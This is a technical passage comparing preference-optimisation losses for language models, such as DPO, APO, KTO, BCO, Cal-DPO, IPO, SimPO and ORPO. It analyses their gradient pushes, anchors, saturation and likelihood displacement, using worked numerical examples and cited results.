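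$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}}{\partial r_w}=\delta(r_w)-\delta(m),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}}{\partial r_l}=\delta(m)$$

Training lowers the loss, so the push on a reward is the negative of the loss's derivative with respect to that reward. For DPO, the push is $+\sigma(-m)$ on the chosen reward and $-\sigma(-m)$ on the rejected one. The next table lists the pushes in the same order. Multiplying them by $\beta$ gives the pushes on the log-probabilities.

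| Rewards (chosen, rejected) | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (start) | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.25, −0.25 | 0, −0.25 |
| 1, −1 | +0.12, −0.12 | +0.20, −0.20 | −0.09, −0.10 |
| 3, 1 | +0.12, −0.12 | +0.05, −0.20 | +0.06, −0.10 |
| −1, −3 | +0.12, −0.12 | +0.20, −0.05 | −0.09, −0.10 |

APO-zero always pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. It pushes harder on the rejected response when both have become more likely, and harder on the chosen response when both have become less likely, as often happens with DPO.

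The pushes are strongest when a reward is at the anchor of zero and weaken as it moves away. The anchor is therefore the point from which each loss measures a rise or a fall, and it does not keep the response's probability near its original value.

### APO-down in detail

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe APO-down as lowering the chosen response and lowering the rejected one even more. But only the first term of the loss pushes the chosen response down. The second term, which widens the margin, pushes it up, so the derivative with respect to the chosen reward is the difference between two slopes.

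At the start, both slopes are 0.25 and cancel exactly. The first training step comes entirely from the downward push on the rejected response. Once the margin opens, $\delta(m)$ drops below $\delta(r_w)$ and the net push on the chosen response turns downward. Suppose that the two rewards could change independently and that each step moved them by the amount of the push:

| Step | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Next push on the chosen reward |
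|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.250 | 0.250 | −0.004 |
| 5 | −0.092 | −1.157 | 1.065 | −0.059 |
| 10 | −0.475 | −2.006 | 1.531 | −0.090 |

For the first few training steps, APO-down mostly penalises the rejected response. The likelihood of the chosen response starts to fall noticeably only after the model has begun to separate the two responses.

The push on the chosen response reverses when its reward is larger in absolute value than the margin, because $\delta(r_w)$ is then the smaller slope. With a positive margin, this can happen in two ways.

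If both responses have become more likely, the chosen reward is always larger than the margin. With rewards of 3 and 1, for example, the table shows an upward push of 0.06 on the chosen response, even though that response has already gained a great deal of probability and APO-down was designed to lower it. Training can still leave this region, because the loss keeps pushing the rejected response down, and the push on the chosen response turns downward again once the rejected reward is below zero.

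The reversal can also happen when the chosen response has fallen a long way and the rejected one is not much lower. With rewards of −3 and −4, the push on the chosen reward is +0.15. APO-down therefore offers some protection against likelihood displacement, since it stops lowering a chosen response whose reward has fallen by more than the margin. This protection would never take effect in the idealised run above. If the fall in the chosen reward ever equalled the margin, the push on the chosen reward would be zero while the rejected reward kept falling, so the margin would exceed the fall again. In a real model, the fall can exceed the margin only because the two responses' gradients interact.

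APO-down's loss can also fall while the margin shrinks. With rewards of 0 and −5, the margin is 5 and the loss is −0.49. If only the chosen reward then drops, to −3, the margin shrinks to 2 but the loss falls to −0.83. A developer who tracks only the margin might wrongly conclude that training had started to fail.

### Saturation

A loss saturates when its gradient becomes so small that further changes in the rewards barely affect it. DPO saturates only when the margin $m$ is large and positive. Its weight $\sigma(-m)$ falls to 0.007 at a margin of 5, but rises towards 1 as the margin becomes more negative. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the model favours the rejected response over the chosen one more than the reference model does.

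The slope $\delta$ is symmetrical, so APO's pushes fade in both directions. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes in its description of APO-zero, the loss is also bounded. It always lies between −1 and 1, whereas the DPO loss has no upper limit. Two pairs with extreme rewards show the difference:

| Rewards (chosen, rejected) | Size of DPO's push on each response | Size of APO-zero's push on each response |
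|---|---|---|
| 3, −3 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| −3, 3 | 0.998 | 0.045 |

In the first row, training has already done what the label requires. DPO's gradient is almost zero, and APO-zero's is about 18 times as large. In the second row, the model has moved in the wrong direction. DPO's gradient is close to its maximum, but APO-zero's is no larger than in the first row.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that this kind of scaling makes training more robust. One plausible benefit is that it limits the damage from mislabelled pairs. If training on the rest of the data keeps moving a pair against its label, the label may be wrong, and the loss stops updating the model on that pair. But the loss can also easily stop updating the model on a correctly labelled pair that is difficult.

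It also weakens APO-zero's protection against displacement. Suppose the chosen reward has fallen to −5, which with $\beta=0.1$ means the chosen response's log-probability has dropped by 50. APO-zero's upward push on that response is then 0.007, about a fortieth of its starting value. If the margin is 2, DPO's upward push on the same response is still 0.119. APO-zero can therefore correct a modest fall in the chosen response's log-probability much better than a large one.

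Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, see a drawback in the continued push on easy pairs. They call APO-zero a "pointwise" loss, because it acts on each reward regardless of the gap between them, and DPO a "pairwise" loss. Shifting both rewards by the same amount usually changes APO-zero's loss but not DPO's, so part of APO-zero's gradient moves the two rewards up or down together. With rewards of −1 and −3, for example, the upward push on the chosen response exceeds the downward push on the rejected one by 0.15. They suggest that this shared movement uses capacity the model could have used for harder pairs, which might explain why pairwise losses did better in some of their experiments.

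The anchor is also meant to control this shared movement. A developer who picks APO-zero has decided that it matters whether both responses became more likely or both became less likely, and some of the training must go towards controlling that. If the shared movement doesn't affect the quality of the model's answers, that effort is wasted. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing it is beneficial.

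Only saturation slows the changes down in either formula. APO-zero approaches its minimum as the chosen reward goes to infinity and the rejected reward to minus infinity. APO-down approaches its minimum as the chosen response becomes impossible and the rejected response becomes even more unlikely. If a model's answers typically score 9 for quality, an answer that scores 8 is only slightly worse, and it would be strange to want the model never to produce one. APO-down determines which way the probabilities move but not how far they should go, so the developer has to control that through $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training.

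### How explicit is the control?

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that APO controls the absolute increase or decrease in each response's likelihood. Later papers have repeated the claim. For example, *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes APO as making each side of the comparison rise or fall "in a predictable way". The derivatives above support this for each reward taken separately, but the two responses share the model's parameters, so an update that changes the likelihood of one can also change the likelihood of the other.

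Yuan and colleagues extend their analysis of gradient entanglement to losses that push on the two responses with different strengths. Let $p_w$ be the upward push on the chosen reward and $p_l$ the downward push on the rejected reward. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ again standing for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and $\eta$ for the step size, one small step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

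$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\beta\left(p_w\|g_w\|^2-p_l\,g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx\eta\beta\left(p_w\,g_w\cdot g_l-p_l\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

These equations also apply directly to APO, which Yuan and colleagues do not discuss. At the start of training, APO-zero has $p_w=p_l=0.25$, while DPO has $p_w=p_l=0.5$. Their first steps therefore have the same direction, but APO-zero's is half as long. This difference largely disappears with RMSProp, the optimiser that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used, because it rescales gradients by their recent size. If DPO's first step lowers the probability of a chosen response, APO-zero's first step will lower it too.

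The losses diverge later. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=5$, and sets $\eta\beta=1$. It gives the approximate change in the chosen log-probability, then in the rejected one.

| Rewards before the step | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.50, −2.00 | −0.25, −1.00 | −1.25, −2.25 |
| −1, −3 | −0.12, −0.48 | +0.56, +0.58 | −0.89, −1.40 |

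Once the chosen reward has fallen to −1 and the rejected reward to −3, DPO continues to lower the probability of the chosen response. APO-zero now raises it, because its push on the chosen response is now more than four times as strong as its push on the rejected one. APO-zero lacked this control at the first step and gains it only after the two rewards have moved apart.

In this example, APO-zero also raises the log-probability of the rejected response, even though the loss term for that response pushes it down. It rises slightly more than the log-probability of the chosen response, so the margin narrows, which never happens in a DPO step under the same approximation.

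Yuan and colleagues' general condition explains the trade-off. When both pushes are positive, the chosen response's probability rises if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is smaller than $(p_w/p_l)\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected response's probability falls if it is smaller than $(p_l/p_w)\|g_l\|^2$. Increasing $p_w/p_l$ makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. They point out that a ratio of $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is 1.5 in this example, would satisfy both. APO-zero's ratio depends on the rewards, not the gradients, so it would match this value only by chance.

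The first step of APO-down depends even more on the shared parameters. The direct push on the chosen response is zero, yet its log-probability falls by 1.25 because its gradient resembles that of the rejected response. If the inner product of the two gradients were negative, the same step would raise the chosen response's log-probability. Yuan and colleagues proved that this inner product is negative for single-token responses in their simplified model, so in that case APO-down would begin by making the chosen response more likely instead of less.

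D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four preference datasets and measured the rewards on 100 held-out pairs from each. On every dataset, APO-zero produced the highest rewards for both the chosen and the rejected responses, and APO-down produced the lowest. DPO's rewards were close to APO-zero's for the initial steps and later came to resemble APO-down's.

This is good evidence that the choice of loss consistently shifts both rewards together, up or down, but weaker evidence that it controls each one separately. APO-zero contains a term that lowers the reward of rejected responses, but it left them with higher rewards than DPO or APO-down did. Entanglement would explain this, since strongly raising the chosen response can also raise a similar rejected response. Entanglement would also fit DPO's early resemblance to APO-zero, because the two losses start in the same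 direction.

### Choosing a variant

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend choosing the loss by comparing the chosen responses with the answers the model gives before training. They recommend APO-zero if the chosen responses are better on average, and APO-down if the model's answers are better. In their own benchmark tests, this rule mostly picked the better loss. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a training tool in the company's open-source TRL library, gives the same advice for choosing between the tool's "apo_zero" and "apo_down" settings.

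To apply the rule, a developer needs information that the preference labels do not contain. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues knew which models had written the responses, so they could use public rankings. A developer who does not know this would have to sample answers from the model being trained and score them alongside the chosen ones. This takes far less computation than online training because it happens only once.

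An average can also hide variation between topics. A model whose answers rate 9 on history questions and 5 on programming may average 7, which would suggest using APO-zero for a dataset of 8s. On the history questions, APO-zero would train the model towards worse answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues acknowledge that a real dataset may not fit either variant as a whole, and suggest choosing a variant for each pair by scoring the pairs with an existing reward model before training.

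This suggestion appears to be untested. A developer using it would also have to score the model's own answer to each prompt, because the scores of the chosen and rejected responses only show how those two compare with each other. The reward model would then have to score accurately enough to detect small differences. Suppose a chosen response merits 8 and the model's answer 7.9. An error of 0.2 in the wrong direction would switch the pair from APO-zero, which raises the chosen response's likelihood, to APO-down, which lowers it. Leaving out the pairs where these two scores are closest, or using plain DPO for them, would reduce the effect of such errors.

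The right variant may also change while the model trains. A model that starts at 7 and improves to 8.5 now scores higher than its chosen responses, but with a label assigned before training, it would still be trained with APO-zero. Repeating the scoring during training would detect the change but sacrifice some of the simplicity that makes offline methods attractive.

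## Other ways to anchor the two responses

APO-zero and APO-down both measure a response's reward from zero. Other losses use different anchors, such as an estimate of how far the whole policy has moved, a running average of rewards, or a fixed target. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) treats DPO and many of its relatives as one family. In each, training is meant to raise the rewards of good responses above a reference point and lower those of bad responses below it. The losses differ mainly in how they set that point and how they score the distance from it. In DPO, the reference point for the chosen response is the reward of the rejected one.

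Some of the losses below have no implicit reward, so it is easier to compare all the losses by their push on log-probabilities. For a loss with an implicit reward, this push is $\beta$ times the push on the reward. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO starts with a push of +0.05 on the chosen response and −0.05 on the rejected one, and APO-zero starts with +0.025 and −0.025.

### KTO and its paired form

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs. Each training example has one response and a label, desirable or undesirable, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The losses for a desirable response $y_w$ and an undesirable response $y_l$ are

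$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(r_w-z)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(z-r_l)\big],\qquad z=\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are 1 by default. The anchor $z$ is the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the policy, so a desirable response has to have a higher implicit reward than the policy's typical output.

Sampling from the policy at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z$ from the responses already in the batch. They pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They don't use each prompt's own response because labelled responses are often unusually good or bad, which makes their rewards larger than is typical. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

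At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and $z$ is zero, so KTO's first pushes are +0.025 and −0.025, the same as APO-zero's. The pushes shrink as a reward moves away from $z$ in either direction, so KTO, like APO-zero, tends to ignore both mislabelled and difficult examples.

To use KTO on a preference dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into a desirable and an undesirable example. With both weights at 1, the two losses add up to

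$$1-\sigma(r_w-z)+\sigma(r_l-z)$$

At $z=0$ this is APO-zero plus a constant, so the paired form of KTO is APO-zero with a moving anchor. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that if the reference model has already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the desirable responses, the estimate of $z$ quickly approaches zero and developers can skip it. In that common setup, the two losses give the same gradients on whole pairs.

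When $z$ does rise, training pushes harder on the chosen response relative to the rejected one. For a pair with rewards of 1 and −1, raising $z$ from 0 to 0.5 increases the push on the chosen response from 0.020 to 0.024 and reduces the push on the rejected one from 0.020 to 0.015. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the moving anchor also makes the model learn exactly what makes a response good, because crudely increasing the response's reward would also raise $z$ and so would not improve the loss. However, they treat $z$ as a constant when they compute the gradient, so it can change the size of a push but does not move the parameters towards a lower KL divergence.

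When Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, was trained on UltraFeedback with KTO, removing the moving anchor $z$ lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 49.5% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and from 52.6% to 49.0% on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Accuracy barely changed on two other benchmarks. DPO scored 40.0% on GSM8K, so most of KTO's advantage there came from something other than the moving anchor.

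The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the ratio between the two pushes from the first step, a control that APO-zero lacks. In the earlier invented example, with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, equal pushes lower the chosen response. With $\lambda_D=1.5$ and $\lambda_U=1$, the first step raises it and still lowers the rejected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones, a range they found by experiment. Even within this range, their results on UltraFeedback are mixed. Raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33 improved the score on a programming benchmark by about 2 points but lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard by 7. They also warn that the rewards of desirable and undesirable responses can both fall if the learning rate is too high, so KTO does not rule out likelihood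 displacement.

### BCO's running average

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) also learns from single labelled responses. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that should separate desirable responses from undesirable ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-b)-\log\sigma(b-r_l)$$

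The anchor $b$ is the midpoint between the average rewards of the desirable and undesirable responses. Jung and colleagues keep it as a running average during training.

They justify the loss by its relation to DPO. Multiplying out the two terms gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}=\log\left(1+e^{-m}+e^{-(r_w-b)}+e^{r_l-b}\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

The BCO loss is therefore always higher than the DPO loss, so lowering it also limits the DPO loss. The two extra terms are smallest when $b$ is midway between the two rewards in a pair. Since the data may contain no pairs, Jung and colleagues use the average rewards over the dataset instead.

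BCO starts with the same pushes as DPO, +0.05 on the chosen response and −0.05 on the rejected one. Each push shrinks towards zero as the reward moves well past $b$ in the intended direction, and its size approaches 0.1 as the reward moves the other way. The table shows the size of each push, first with $b$ fixed at zero and then with $b$ set to the average of the pair's two rewards.

| Rewards (chosen, rejected) | $b$ fixed at zero | $b$ at the pair's average |
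|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 0.027, 0.027 | 0.027, 0.027 |
| 3, 1 | 0.005, 0.073 | 0.027, 0.027 |
| −1, −3 | 0.073, 0.005 | 0.027, 0.027 |

When both responses have lost probability, a loss with a fixed anchor pushes the chosen response's probability up strongly. BCO's anchor $b$ falls along with the rewards, so this strong push disappears for a typical pair. For such a pair, BCO depends only on the margin, like DPO, and protects no better than DPO against displacement. It still gives extra support to a chosen response whose reward has fallen further than the rest of the dataset's.

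*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) credits the moving anchor with preserving informative gradients across samples. This fits the last row of the table, where the fixed anchor leaves almost no push on the rejected response. Jung and colleagues measured the anchor's effect by training StableLM-2-1.6B on rated responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trained model won 12.18% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses when $b$ was zero and 13.75% with the running average, an improvement they call slight. The full method reached 16.16% because it also reweights the undesirable examples when their prompts differ from those of the desirable ones. For example, a deployed model that writes well but programs badly collects most of its negative ratings on programming prompts.

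BCO uses $\log\sigma$ where KTO uses $\sigma$, so its gradient doesn't vanish on examples the model gets badly wrong. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made the same change in KTO, its GSM8K score fell by 11 points, but Jung and colleagues found that BCO performed about as well as KTO on preference pairs. The experiments used different anchors, models and tests, so they don't show which function is better in general.

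### Fixed targets and thresholds

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each response a target. Write $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, which are their implicit rewards divided by $\beta$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\ell_w-\ell_l)+\left(\ell_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\left(\ell_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

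The targets correspond to implicit rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the chosen response should become $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected response about 1/148 as likely. The first pushes are +10.5 on the chosen response and −10.5 on the rejected one. The squared terms supply 10 of the 10.5 in each case, so Cal-DPO behaves much more like a regression onto two fixed values than like DPO. Its pushes stop very close to the targets and reverse beyond them, whereas APO-zero, KTO and BCO have no such stopping point.

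Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7b-sft on UltraFeedback and found that the reward of the chosen responses fell below zero with DPO but rose and stayed positive with Cal-DPO. This confirms that the targets control the update direction in practice, but it does not by itself show that the direction was right.

A softer version of the same idea penalises the chosen response for falling below a threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, developed it for models that take images as well as text. To the DPO loss they add one term that compares the same response with the original image and with a cropped one, and another that anchors the chosen response at a threshold $t$:

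$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-t)$$

The default is $t=0$. Without the image term, the initial pushes are +0.10 on the chosen response and −0.05 on the rejected one. The anchor's contribution to the upward push grows as the chosen response loses probability. At a reward of −5 it is 0.099, so this loss should correct a large fall much better than APO-zero, whose push is almost zero at that point. The anchor is a penalty that other parts of the loss can outweigh, although Wang and colleagues say that it forces the reward to be positive.

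They also tested the anchor separately on MMHalBench, which measures how often a model invents things about an image and scores its answers from 0 to 6. The model was Bunny-v1.0-3B:

| | Without the image term | With the image term |
|---|---|---|
| Without the anchor | 2.28 | 2.50 |
| With the anchor | 2.36 | 2.96 |

The anchor alone added 0.08 to DPO's score, but it added 0.46 when the image term was present. A second anchor that pushed the reward of the rejected response below zero raised the score only to 2.98 and made results on another benchmark slightly worse. Anchoring the chosen response seems to have been enough here, although the differences are too small to conclude much about anchoring rejected responses in general.

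*Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proposes UAPO, whose anchor is a function that estimates the uncertainty introduced when people or models label the data. Like KTO and BCO, UAPO can learn from unpaired responses.

### Why these losses can harm a stronger model

KTO, BCO, Cal-DPO and the anchor in mDPO are all meant to make the chosen response more likely. In DPO's derivation, the ideal log-ratio of a response is $r/\beta-\log Z(x)$, where $r$ is now the true reward and $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. A response should therefore become more likely than it is under the reference model only if $r/\beta$ is greater than $\log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term cancels in DPO, but it matters when a loss sets a target for a single response, and Cal-DPO's targets omit it.

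Suppose that all the reference model's responses to a prompt have the same reward, $r_0$. Then $\log Z(x)=r_0/\beta$, and the ideal log-ratio becomes

$$\frac{r-r_0}{\beta}$$

This agrees with the rule for choosing an APO variant and also gives the size of the ideal change. The next table shows that change for the earlier pair with scores of 8 and 6, using Cal-DPO's rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 and $\beta=0.1$. One point of quality then corresponds to half a unit of reward.

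| Quality of the model's own answers | Ideal change in chosen log-probability | Ideal change in rejected log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +20 | +10 |
| 7 | +5 | −5 |
| 9 | −5 | −15 |

Cal-DPO's targets are correct only in the middle row, where the model's answers in effect fall halfway between the chosen and rejected responses. The other three losses have no numerical targets, but their direct push on the chosen response is always upward, which is the wrong direction in the last row. KTO's moving anchor doesn't fix this because it never reverses the push.

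For a reference model that performs very well, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ above 0.1 and up to 0.5. The updates then shrink after a smaller change in log-probability, which limits the damage but doesn't correct their direction. They also expect the reward of desirable responses to stay flat in some of these cases, because the reference model is hard to improve.

The problem is less likely when users rate the model's own responses. A response that earns a thumbs-up is probably better than the model's average, so it makes sense to raise its probability. The problem is more likely when a developer converts an old preference dataset and labels every chosen response as desirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call it naive to assume that every chosen response is desirable, but do so for simplicity.

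KTO's separate labels also offer a way round this problem. For responses with numerical scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labelling those above a threshold desirable and those below it undesirable. If a developer set the threshold at the score of the model's own answers, both responses in the pair would be undesirable for a model whose answers score 9 and desirable for one whose answers score 4. KTO would then push in the right direction even in the case neither APO variant covers. Because both responses would have the same label, the developer would need to weight them differently to preserve the preference for one over the other.

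Comparing averages may still give the wrong answer, because $Z(x)$ gives far more weight to a model's best responses. Suppose that 90% of a model's responses have a reward of 7 and 10% have a reward of 9. The average is 7.2, below the chosen response's reward of 8, yet $\log Z(x)$ is about 7.7 and the ideal change in the chosen log-probability is $5-7.7=-2.7$. The best policy would shift probability to the model's own responses with a reward of 9. A larger $\beta$ or a smaller difference in reward between the responses weakens this effect.

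### Supporting the chosen response

A developer who wants to keep DPO's margin can add protection for the chosen response. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the reward of the chosen response is negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,-r_w)\big)$$

The anchor is a floor at zero on the chosen response's log-probability ratio to the reference model. While the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model, the loss is identical to DPO's. Below that point, the loss pushes the chosen response up $1+\lambda$ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down.

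In the invented example with an inner product of 5, the first step lowers the probability of the chosen response, just as DPO does. With $\lambda=5$, the penalty then makes the upward push on the chosen response six times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one, so the next step raises both probabilities. If the steps are small, training alternates between these two kinds of step. The chosen response then stays near its original probability, while the probability of the rejected response falls on average.

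Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO*, however, that DPO-Positive can still reach its minimum by making the rejected response impossible, whatever happens to the chosen one. The upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one share a weight that shrinks as the penalised margin grows. With rewards of −1 and −20 and $\lambda=5$, that margin is 14 and the upward push has practically vanished, although the chosen response is still less likely than under the reference model.

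Another option is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss for the chosen response, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

This term does not refer to the reference model. It keeps pushing until the chosen response has a probability of 1, so in effect it anchors the response to a value that no long response will reach. With $\alpha=1$, the first push on the chosen response is 1.05, of which DPO contributes 0.05. DPO's share then shrinks as the margin grows. Cho and colleagues conclude that a small $\alpha$ fails to fix DPO's problem and a large one can pull the policy far from the reference model. When they plotted the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, it still looked like DPO's at $\alpha=0.1$, behaved as intended at 1 and became extreme at 10.

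These values don't transfer directly to every training program. If a program averages the added term over the tokens of a 200-token response, a weight of 1 contributes a push of only 0.005, a tenth of DPO's.

Supporting the chosen response does not always improve results, even in mathematics, where losing a correct solution should hurt accuracy. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trained three models on correct and incorrect solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

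| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with likelihood term | DPO-Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.75 | 47.85 | 45.30 | 44.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.56 | 45.58 | 45.65 | 47.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.63 | 29.66 | 29.49 | 25.04 |

DPO-Positive was better than DPO for one model and clearly worse for the other two. The likelihood term made little difference except for Qwen3, where it lowered the score by about 2.5 points. Yet Oh and colleagues also found that the updates from correct and incorrect solutions opposed each other more strongly on MATH than on film reviews or general dialogues, and that the incorrect solutions had the larger gradients. Under these conditions, DPO should lower the probability of the chosen response. The results may be poor because raising the probability of the correct solution more strongly also raises that of the incorrect one, as in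 the invented example, since the two share many steps.

### Limiting the push on the rejected response

Bounded-DPO, which Cho and colleagues propose themselves, limits how much a loss can gain from lowering the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability with a mixture of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. In terms of the chosen reward, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(r_w-\beta\log\left[\lambda\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+1-\lambda\right]\right)$$

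with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Even if the rejected response becomes impossible, the expression in square brackets can't fall below $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the rejected response can therefore contribute at most 0.069 to the margin. The rest has to come from the chosen response.

The first push is +0.05 on the chosen response and −0.025 on the rejected one. Once the rejected response's log-probability has dropped by 5, the push on it has shrunk to about 0.0003. The push on the chosen response lasts much longer. Its weight falls to 0.12, the value DPO reaches at a margin of 2, only after the chosen log-probability has risen by about 19.

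Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times its original probability if the loss never rises during training. The expression inside $\sigma$ starts at zero, so a loss that never rises keeps $r_w$ at or above $\beta\log(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability, or 0.69 in log-probability.

The proof covers a dataset with one pair. In ordinary training, the average loss can fall while the loss on a particular pair rises, and then the guarantee doesn't hold for that pair. Bounded-DPO also relies heavily on raising the probability of the chosen response, so it is a poor choice for a model that already writes better answers than the chosen ones.

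IPO (identity preference optimisation), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, limits the margin itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\ell_w-\ell_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the initial pushes on the chosen and rejected responses are +10 and −10. They weaken steadily, stop when the difference between the two log-ratios reaches 5, and reverse if it grows larger. DPO, by contrast, rewards a larger difference without limit, even when every label agrees.

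IPO's finite target limits overfitting to the labels, but it does not anchor either response. Chosen and rejected log-ratios of 5 and 0 give the same loss as −20 and −25, so the chosen response can still lose probability, as Razin and colleagues observed. Cal-DPO applies the same kind of squared penalty to each response separately.

### SimPO and ORPO: no reference model

Training without a reference model needs less memory and computation, but the loss then has no term for how likely a response was at the start. It treats a response that has gained probability the same as one that was always likely, so it cannot anchor responses at "no change" from their initial probability.

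SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, compares the average log-probability per token and asks for a gap of at least $\gamma$. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

SimPO's first push depends on how the model already ranks the pair. With $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$, and a chosen and a rejected response of 40 tokens each, log-probabilities of −50 and −48, as in the first example of DPO, give pushes of +0.038 and −0.038. If the log-probabilities start at −40 and −80, the model already ranks the responses correctly by a wide margin, and the pushes are only +0.013 and −0.013. DPO would start with pushes of the same size on both pairs. SimPO's pushes fade after the scaled gap passes $\gamma$ but never reach zero.

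Dividing by length also weakens the push on the longer response. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, the loss pushes the chosen response's total log-probability up twice as strongly as it pushes the rejected one's down. This should give some protection against displacement in pairs with a long rejected response, and Razin and colleagues found that such pairs were common among those most at risk. When the chosen response is longer, dividing by length should increase the risk of displacement.

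Najafi and Fyshe (2026) note in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* that SimPO, which they write without the division by length, has to rely on $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to limit how far the policy drifts. They trained models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters and found that performance on general language tasks was sensitive to $\beta$ with both SimPO and DPO, so SimPO's lack of a reference model can't be the only cause.

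ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in 2024, combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Let $P(y)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens. The loss adds a preference term, based on the odds $P/(1-P)$, to the usual loss for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log P(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)}-\log\frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right)$$

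For the pair with log-probabilities of −50 and −48, 40 tokens each and $\lambda=0.1$, the initial pushes are +0.027 on the chosen response and −0.002 on the rejected one. The upward push is about 14 times as strong as the downward one and ends only when the chosen response has probability 1, as with DPO's added likelihood term. This objective makes sense for a model that has had no supervised fine-tuning and needs to learn from the chosen responses, but it is the wrong one for a model that already writes better responses than those.

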